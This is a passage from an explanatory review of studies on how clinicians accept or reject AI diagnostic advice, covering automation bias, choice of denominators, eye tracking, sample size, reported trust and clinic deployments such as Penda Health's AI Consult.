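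The AI's misses also vary in severity. A clinician who accepts ten misses may have overlooked ten slow-growing tumours or ten that needed surgery that week. Researchers can grade the harm of each error before the study starts, much as the NOHARM benchmark grades the actions in a treatment plan, and report a rate for each grade.

### Clinician experience

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. The clinicians first worked alone, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's answer beside each one. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 of the images. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 64% alone to 90% with the AI.

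| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Initial disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| AI's answer accepted | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) | 395 (79.2%) |
| Correct after accepting | 48 of 50 (96.0%) | 152 of 157 (96.8%) | 179 of 188 (95.2%) | 379 of 395 (95.9%) |
| Correct after rejecting | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

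The professors had somewhat more reason to reject the AI's advice, because their initial readings were more often correct. But the AI was wrong on only five images, so the three professors could have received wrong advice in at most 15 readings. The AI was therefore right in at least 61 of their 76 disagreements with it (80%), but they accepted its advice in 66% of those disagreements. Their final accuracy was 89.7%, below the senior residents' 93.8%.

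The 95.9% is weak evidence of good judgment, because the AI was right in 87% to 90% of all the disagreements and clinicians who accepted its answers at random would have done nearly as well. The published counts imply a RAIR of 84% to 87% and an RSR of about 70%, though the RSR comes from readings of at most five images.

The clinicians changed 384 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of the harmful changes, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's. A measure limited to cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed, such as RSR, would have included only the other 13.

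Yi and colleagues attribute the 33 to ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image three months apart. That is plausible, but the same variation must also have turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the AI can't have caused all 384 improvements. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how many to subtract.

Experience seems to make clinicians less likely to accept some false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. This matches the pattern in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

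An autism study appears to show the same thing more strongly, but with very little data. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each. For two of the records, software highlighted behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a conclusion. Participants decided correctly 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right (20 of 32 decisions) and 40.0% when it was wrong (4 of 10).

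| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |

The interaction between training and the correctness of the suggestion was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but leads clinicians to neglect valid advice. Ten decisions are too few to support this conclusion. The 95% interval is 0% to 60% for 0 of 4 and 22% to 96% for 4 of 6. The significance test also treats the decisions as independent, although each participant made two with the software.

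All ten decisions concerned two children. Six were about a child whose record included a sentence, left in accidentally by the researchers, stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Only two of six participants decided this case correctly with the software, and only three of six without it, so the case may have been hard to judge.

### Which denominator shows the harm

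The choice of denominator can make harm look rare. In a larger trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In 12 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.2%), a pathologist who was right without AI adopted its wrong answer, but that denominator includes pairs in which the AI was right.

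The AI was right in 97.7% of the readings, which therefore can't show whether pathologists reject incorrect predictions. It was wrong in only 120 readings, and the pathologists had diagnosed just 34 of those correctly without AI.

| Denominator | Right answers lost to wrong AI advice |
|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Readings in which the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 (10%) |
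| Readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it | 12 of 34 (35%) |

The 10% is therefore a better guide than the 0.2%, but it still understates how readily pathologists gave up correct answers, because in 86 of the 120 readings they had no correct answer to give up. In the other 34, they gave it up 35% of the time, which corresponds to an RSR of 65%. Even if all 34 readings were independent, the 95% interval for that 35% would be about 21% to 52%. By the broader measure of over-reliance, pathologists accepted the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%).

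These rates differ slightly from the ones defined earlier, because half of the pathologists read the cases with AI first. The reading without AI shows what a pathologist concluded on another occasion, and some of the differences between the two readings are due to chance. Pathologists were right without AI and wrong with it in 32 pairs. The AI was right in 20 of these, so, as in the ear study, most of the lost answers were not due to wrong advice.

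The pathologists made many more errors by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice. In 324 readings, the AI was right but the pathologist was wrong both with and without it. In another 473, the pathologist was wrong alone but right with AI.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 physicians question virtual patients by voice, with and without AI. The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations with AI. The physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those 51 (56.9%), or 20.7% of all 140. Unlike the lung trial, this study also recorded how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the AI's suggestion, because the software generated suggestions in the consultations without AI but did not display them.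 When these hidden suggestions were wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). Seeing the suggestion may therefore explain about 17 percentage points of the 56.9%, and even that difference could be due to chance.

### Confidence and difficulty

Guo, Zhang and colleagues also divided the lung cases into thirds by the AI's confidence, which the pathologists never saw.

| AI's confidence | AI accuracy | Pathologists without AI | Pathologists with AI |
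|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.8% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Middle | 100% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| High | 100% | 88.0% | 95.5% |

Every AI error fell in the lowest-confidence third of predictions, so the trial provides no evidence on whether pathologists would reject incorrect advice given with higher confidence. Accepting every prediction in the other two-thirds would have prevented about 186 of the 438 errors that pathologists made with AI. Even in the lowest-confidence third, they would have done better by always accepting the advice.

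The researchers also divided the cases into thirds by difficulty. AI raised pathologists' accuracy from 60.4% to 80.1% in the hardest third and from 90.0% to 95.8% in the middle third. It made no difference in the easiest third, where pathologists were already 99% accurate. According to the published accuracies, 13 of the 15 cases that the AI got wrong were in the hardest third, where pathologists were least likely to notice the errors.

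The effect of AI varied more with case difficulty in the primary care study, where AI appeared to raise accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. However, both studies defined hard cases as those their own participants often got wrong without AI. Some cases will count as hard only because those participants had bad luck, which will make AI look more helpful on those cases than it was.

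The primary care study had only about three consultations without AI for each case. Suppose all its cases were equally hard and physicians were right 65% of the time with or without AI. By chance, they would get at most one out of three right without AI in about 28% of the cases. Accuracy in those cases would average 28% without AI and 65% with it, so the AI would appear to raise accuracy by 37 points even though it had no effect. In another 27% of cases, physicians would get all three right without AI, and the AI would appear to lower accuracy by 35 points.

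AI may well help most with hard cases, since cases do differ in difficulty and the study's statistical model may remove some of this distortion. Cusacovich and colleagues present the result as exploratory. The lung trial is less vulnerable to the distortion because it had eight readings without AI for each case. Researchers can avoid the problem by having clinicians outside the study grade the difficulty of the cases in advance.

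It is also unclear whether clinicians rely more on advice when they find a case hard. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in advice on cases they found harder. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones.

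### Patient groups

An AI that is equally accurate for two groups of patients can still widen the gap in their care if clinicians use its advice better for one group. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Without AI, both types of physician were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers chose an AI with very similar accuracy across skin tones. Its suggestions improved the accuracy of both types of physician by more than a third, but primary care physicians improved more on light skin, so the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin grew.

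Reporting acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately for each patient group could show whether physicians reject more correct suggestions or accept more incorrect ones when the patient has dark skin. Physicians' experience may contribute to the gap between light and dark skin. Without AI, that gap was seven points among primary care physicians who said that most or all of their patients were white.

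### How many decisions a rate needs

Each division leaves fewer decisions in each group. For a rate p, the number of independent decisions needed for a 95% margin of error m is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

A study needs about 350 decisions on wrong advice (3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.0025) to estimate a 65% rejection rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the AI errs 5% of the time, clinicians must make about 7,000 decisions in total to include that many on wrong advice.

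| Decisions on wrong advice | Margin around 65% | Total decisions if the AI errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | 500 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 2,000 |
| 350 | ±5 points | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 20,000 |

In the citation study by Chanda and colleagues, the RSR for passages that seemed supportive came from 23 decisions, which is close to the top row of the table. Estimating separate rates for misses and false alarms at three levels of difficulty, each with a five-point margin, would require 350 decisions in each of the six groups. If the groups were equally common, the study would need 42,000 decisions in total, or 7,000 per group. For RSR, the number per group rises to 14,000 if clinicians are right at first in half of the cases with wrong advice.

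These figures assume that every decision is independent. In practice, several clinicians read each case, and an error that fools one will probably fool others. If m clinicians read each case and their decisions on it have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of decisions = actual number / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The 120 readings with wrong advice in the lung trial came from eight pathologists reading the same 15 cases. If readings of the same case have a correlation of 0.3, which is only an assumption, the 120 readings are equivalent to about 39 independent decisions. Decisions by the same clinician are also correlated, which reduces that number further. Recruiting more pathologists would help very little, because even an unlimited number reading these 15 cases would give the equivalent of only 50 independent decisions, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The breakdown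 by task is even less reliable. Pathologists ended with the right diagnosis in 13 of 24 readings when the AI was wrong about whether a tumour had started in the lung, and in 2 of 24 when it was wrong about the type of lung cancer, but each figure comes from only three cases.

### Enriched samples

Researchers can reduce the number of decisions they need by using an *enriched* sample, with planted errors or extra cases of disease. To get 350 decisions in which the AI's advice is wrong, a study needs 7,000 decisions in total if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, but about 1,170 if it is wrong in 30%.

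Enrichment changes the mix of cases, but researchers can correct for that by weighting the rate for each case type by how common that type is in practice. Sossavi and colleagues did this for a prevalence of 0.6% and estimated that an AI first reader would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 screens, compared with 168 for a human first reader.

Weighting can't correct for a change in behaviour. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) describes an experiment without AI in which researchers slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice. After this addition, about 1% of the practice's cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists also read the cases in a laboratory set with a much higher share of cancers. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in normal work than in the laboratory.

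An enriched study may overestimate how often radiologists catch cancers that an AI misses, and Sossavi and colleagues warn against treating their own correction rates as estimates for routine screening. Comparisons between groups of radiologists within such a study are more reliable because both groups read the same unusual mix of cases, although the difference between them could be smaller or larger when disease is rare. A hospital could check this by inserting a few cases with known AI errors into routine work, as long as someone corrects the result before it reaches a patient's record.

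## Attention, checking and reported trust

Acceptance and rejection rates do not show how clinicians reached their decisions. Two radiologists may both accept a correct AI label, one after comparing it with the X-ray and the other without looking at the X-ray. If they started with the same opinion, both cases get the same three-digit code. The difference matters when the AI makes a mistake, which may not happen for many cases. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, a radiologist who accepts every answer without checking has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no errors in the next 20 cases.

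Researchers also measure what clinicians look at, what they open, how long they take and how hard they seem to be working. They ask clinicians how confident they are and how much they trust the system.

### What each measure records

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person is looking, often 60 or 100 times a second. Software groups these readings into *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers mark out areas such as the scan, the AI's answer and the explanation, then count the fixations in each.

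| Measure | How researchers take it |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | Add up the time that the eyes rest in an area |
| Time to first fixation | Time how long the eyes take to reach an area; comparing areas gives the order of first looks |
| Switches | Count how often the gaze moves between the AI's answer and the image |
| Coverage | Calculate the share of the image that the person looked at or near |
| Decision time | Time the interval from the start of the case, or from the advice, to the final answer |
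| Evidence opened | Count clicks that enlarge an image or open a source or explanation (audit logs can hold similar data in live record systems) |
| Pupil size and blink rate | Measure them with the eye tracker; pupils tend to widen and blinking to slow during mental effort |
| Workload scale | Ask for ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and so on, as in the NASA-TLX questionnaire |
| Confidence change | Subtract the confidence rating given before the advice from the one given after it |

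Pupils also respond to light, which is a problem when clinicians move between bright and dark images. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used blink rate, which earlier research suggests does not depend on brightness.

### An evidence card for chest X-rays

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation can get clinicians to look at the image again. Twenty-six medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 attending physicians each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Each X-ray came with a recommendation presented as an AI's. The researchers made this advice correct for 18 X-rays and wrong for six, and did not tell participants how often it was wrong.

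Only half of the participants could open an "evidence card", which named a part of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there. It gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap. Within each half, the researchers also varied whether the background text made a mistake sound serious, but this had no clear effect on gaze.

When the advice was wrong, participants with the card switched between the advice and the X-ray an average of 8.5 times per case, and those without it 6.0 times. Participants with the card also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3). The share of decision time spent on the X-ray hardly differed between the groups, so those with the card looked longer because they took longer overall. The card also increased switching when the advice was right, but only by about half as much.

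Han and colleagues separately recorded whether participants took any step to check the advice, such as enlarging the image, inspecting part of it or opening the card. Their published percentages imply these counts for the wrong recommendations:

| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations judged | 168 | 168 |
| Participant took a recorded step to check | 48 (29%) | 63 (38%) |
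| Rejected after a recorded check | 29 of 48 (60%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 57 of 120 (48%) | 53 of 105 (50%) |
| All correct rejections | 86 (51.2%) | 95 (56.5%) |

Participants rejected wrong advice more often when they had taken a recorded step to check it. But they chose when to check, and may have checked because they already doubted the advice. The measure also differed between the two groups, because only one had a card to open. And participants made 110 of the 181 correct rejections without a recorded check, probably because they could study the X-ray without using the mouse.

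It is unclear whether the card improved rejection. The difference is nine decisions out of 168, or about five percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 16 even if all the decisions were independent. Both rates are also close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Han and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis. They report that participants with the card accepted wrong advice unchecked less often, in 52 cases rather than 63, but this drop was not statistically significant. The contrast with correct advice was significant, and participants with the card were, if anything, more likely to accept correct advice unchecked.

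Every participant received wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so they may have looked at wrong advice more partly because of those particular images. This does not affect the comparison between participants with and without the card, but the group with the card included more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28).

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care unit

Nagendran and colleagues studied gaze in a more realistic setting. Physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses entered a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. For each one, they prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw an AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation on a large screen, and then confirmed or changed their prescription. For two patients, the researchers set the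 AI's doses dangerously high or low.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked physicians whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Across all 38 participants, physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion as well raises the first figure to 92%.

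The physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations per patient compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

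The physicians may not have needed to check further, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and an experienced physician could probably see the danger from the numbers alone. The explanations would not have helped much, since the researchers showed the same ones with each patient's safe and unsafe doses. Physicians might have gone back to the chart if the error had been subtler, or they might have missed it.

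The extra looking may also have been a result of doubt rather than a cause of rejection. If looking longer helped physicians resist bad advice, those who looked more should have moved less towards the unsafe doses. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of fixations and the weight of advice, whether the advice was safe or unsafe, but they had gaze data for only 19 physicians and could easily have missed a moderate one.

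Only six of the 19 physicians with gaze data were senior, compared with 55% of all 38, so about 15 of the 19 without gaze data were senior. Festor and colleagues nevertheless report no evidence that losing half of the gaze data biased the sample.

The physicians blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, compared with 12.0 times while looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have read the AI's output less closely. But blink rate had no clear relationship with the AI's influence on their doses. Festor and colleagues also found no significant link between eye-based measures of mental load and the estimated difficulty of the scenarios, so it is doubtful that these measures worked well here.

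Seeking a second opinion is a form of checking that eye tracking would miss, and it may be the most useful response to doubtful advice. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, 57% after seeing unsafe advice and 36% after seeing safe advice. Those with under five years of intensive-care experience asked for one more often than the others (70% against 28%).

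### Searching mammograms

Searching matters more on a mammogram, where a cancer can be small and anywhere in the breast. In an experiment reported in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, they looked at or near 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4. They also distinguished cancers from healthy cases better, with their AUC rising from 0.93 to 0.97. The radiologists thus made better decisions while searching less of the breast, presumably because the AI usually directed them to the right place.

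The AI was almost perfect on these mammograms, with an AUC of 0.99, and rated none of the cancers as low risk. The experiment therefore can't show how much a narrower search harms detection when the AI misses a cancer entirely.

In the 2026 mammography experiment with planned AI errors, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed than they did without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation bias in action* that readers made 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. Such a small drop is unlikely to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. They probably looked at much the same places but judged what they saw differently when the AI had left it unmarked.

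On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with AI and 21% without it. The tool marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured readers. In an example shown by AuntMinnie, the AI's marks on a healthy mammogram scored between 10 and 35, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. Taib and colleagues found fixations on false alarms were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds against 0.56), but in AuntMinnie's report of the later journal article, the shorter fixations were on cancers that the AI missed. The difference is too small to matter much in either case.

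These experiments do not show that clinicians who look longer at incorrect advice reliably reject it more often. In intensive care, physicians looked longer at unsafe advice and mostly rejected it, but those who looked longer were not clearly less influenced. In the mammography experiment with planned errors, readers' gaze barely changed, while their accuracy changed a great deal, worsening on misses and improving on false alarms.

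A small study of chest X-rays suggests that looking at little of the image may be a warning sign that a reader will accept false AI marks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box marked a real nodule, one radiologist typically took about five seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. Of the 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, the fast reader judged two correctly, and the others 10 and 11. But the fast reader had also done worse on the same X-rays without boxes (seven correct, while the others got all 12), so part of the difference is skill. Only one reader in the study showed this pattern, so it may not hold for others.

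Matsumoto and colleagues also found that boxes increased coverage by 10.5 percentage points, the opposite of Gommers' result. Gommers measured coverage as the area around each fixation, whereas Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze path crossed, even if the eyes did not stop there. The three radiologists also read all the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may have become quicker with practice.

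### Looking without recognising

Gaze shows where the eyes rest, but a person can look straight at a cancer and dismiss it. Researchers divide missed findings into *search errors*, where the eyes never reach the abnormality, *recognition errors*, where they rest on it only briefly, and *decision errors*, where they rest on it for longer but the clinician still does not report it. Gommers' radiologists missed cancers in 165 of 900 readings without AI and 115 with it. Applying the published shares to those totals gives approximate numbers for each kind:

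| Why the radiologist missed the cancer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |

The changes in the shares could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, AI roughly halved the first two kinds of error but reduced the third much less. In both conditions, radiologists looked at most of the cancers they missed for long enough that a simple dwell-time measure would have counted those cancers as checked.

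People can miss even a large object when their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

Decision time is just as ambiguous, since a clinician may pause because of care, confusion or a crowded screen. In the mammography experiment with planned errors, median reading times were 25 seconds for cases without AI marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. In Gommers' experiment, AI made almost no difference to the average time, but radiologists spent five seconds less on mammograms that the AI rated low risk and about ten seconds more on those it rated medium-high.

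The ten extra seconds did not clearly improve the radiologists' judgment. In the medium-high group, they recalled more of the women with cancer (89 of 144 readings instead of 79), but also more of the women without it (29 of 48 instead of 26). They seem to have become more suspicious without becoming better at telling the two apart, although the readings for women without cancer come from only four mammograms.

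Clinicians may also behave differently because they know someone is watching. Matsumoto and colleagues told their radiologists that a device would track their eyes, but not why. The intensive-care physicians wore glasses wired to a laptop in a backpack while a researcher recorded their answers. Clinicians who are being watched may check more thoroughly than they would on an ordinary shift, so their dwell times and coverage are probably a poor guide to routine work. Comparisons between two conditions are safer if clinicians know they are being watched in both. But if the tracker makes everyone careful, an explanation that would help a hurried clinician may appear to make no difference.

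### Changes in confidence

Campagner and colleagues' index of appropriate reliance already uses changes in confidence, but an average change doesn't show on its own whether clinicians have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If confidence rose by one point on a ten-point scale whether the AI confirmed a right answer or a wrong one, clinicians would feel surer of both without distinguishing between them any better. Researchers therefore need to report the change separately for each of the eight reliance patterns.

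The reasons for a change in confidence matter too. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed, and one was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper suggests that these residents may have been passively reassured, without looking at the image again. A resident who feels surer for that reason may be less likely to ask a colleague about a doubtful case, and this would not show up in the acceptance rate or the accuracy of that reading.

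### Trust on a questionnaire

Most of these studies measure trust by asking clinicians about a system, and acceptance by observing what they do with its advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* measured both in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 10 correct and 11 wrong. They also rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they would be to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost 10 points.

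After adjustment for case difficulty and other factors, participants' reported trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, which is compatible with this difference because their trust in wrong advice was not low. Under the study's statistical model, a typical nurse with up to ten years' experience and an easier case would give a trust score of about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong advice.

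Participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious, since the AI was wrong more than half the time and they saw the result after every case. By the signal detection measures, they could partly tell wrong advice from correct advice (d′ ≈ 0.98) but were too reluctant to reject advice. Their criterion c was about 0.49, whereas the best value was about −0.1, because both kinds of mistake carried the same ten-point penalty.

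The rates depend slightly on how the researchers treated missing answers. Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each case, and the researchers counted a missed deadline as a rejection, which happened 50 times. Excluding those 50 decisions raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 51.7% and lowers rejection of correct advice from 16.5% to 13.1%.

General attitudes to AI did not reliably predict trust in particular recommendations. Participants who had said at the start that they wanted to use AI gave higher trust scores, but those who had said they trusted AI did not clearly give higher scores after adjustment for other factors. Ratings of explanations can also be misleading. The intensive-care physicians rated the AI's explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but physicians who rated a type of explanation as more useful did not look at it more.

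Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from healthcare AI (*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*). They write that most evaluations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, but researchers define and measure such properties in many ways and have not agreed on a common framework.

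The pilot's trust score combines attitudes with predicted behaviour, since in the third question participants estimate how likely they are to act on the advice. Answers to the three questions were closely correlated, so they have something in common, but that doesn't show that the score predicts acceptance. Han and colleagues, by contrast, define agreement with the AI as "adoption" and state that it does not measure trust.

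The pilot's researchers did not test whether the participants who gave a wrong recommendation a low trust score were the ones who rejected it. They could do so by plotting the acceptance curve against trust scores instead of the AI's stated confidence. If participants accepted 80% of the wrong advice they scored above 4 and only 20% of the rest, a low score would help predict that a clinician would reject the advice. If they accepted about half of the wrong advice at every score, the scores would be almost no help in predicting what they would do.

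## Acceptance and rejection in working clinics

Suppose a clinician diagnoses a chest infection in a child and prescribes an antibiotic. The AI warns that the infection looks viral, the clinician deletes the prescription, and the child recovers within a week. The child might well have recovered either way, and nobody tests for a virus, so it never becomes clear whether the warning was right. The record may show only that the clinician prescribed no antibiotic, and a researcher reading it later would not know that the clinician had planned to prescribe one.

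Experiments avoid both problems by design, and researchers can insert errors into the AI advice instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Clinic studies, however, observe clinicians who are responsible for real patients and have others waiting.

Some systems make up for the missing initial decision by saving the clinician's note from before the advice appeared. Others log advice for a comparison group without showing it to the clinicians, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulated consultations.

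### Judging cases afterwards

Clinic studies often use *adjudication* to determine whether advice was right. Experts review finished cases and judge both the advice and the clinician's response. The result depends heavily on which cases they review. If a clinician misses a pneumonia and the AI raises no alert, the AI has in effect advised that nothing is wrong, and the clinician has accepted that advice. A review of alerts will leave out this visit. Suppose clinicians make errors in 300 of 1,000 visits, and the AI flags 120 of those visits and 30 others. Experts who read only the 150 alerts will find that the AI was right 80% of the time, but they won't learn that it missed 180 of the 300 errors. A random sample of all visits would include some of the errors the AI missed.

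Adjudicators also judge from the written record, without examining the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so their decisions had no consequences for the patients.

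Academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 patients they had never met, whose plans the examining physicians had rated as especially harmful or much changed by the feedback. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by 16 percentage points. The examining physicians found errors in 93% of the same plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only about four points, which could be due to chance. Among all 450 patients in the main comparison, the drop was one point.

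Abaluck and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the academic physicians gave more credit for treating. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risk better, or the physicians on site may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. It isn't clear who was right, but a study that used only the academic physicians as reviewers would have reported a clear benefit.

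### Visits that end with a red alert

The largest body of evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

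*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. Penda gave the AI tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. By implication, the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

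When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed about whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (κ between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A systematic bias would be more serious, and one is possible because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

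Penda tracked how clinicians responded using the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of at least one section was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the AI checks the section again and will probably return yellow or green. For clinicians without the tool, the AI ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts without displaying them.

At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering alerts. The share of their visits in which at least one section was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall in the other group.

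An alert left in red is not necessarily a mistaken rejection. The clinician may never have seen it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The clinician may also have been right to leave the plan alone, as the panel's ratings show:

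| AI's last check of that section | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

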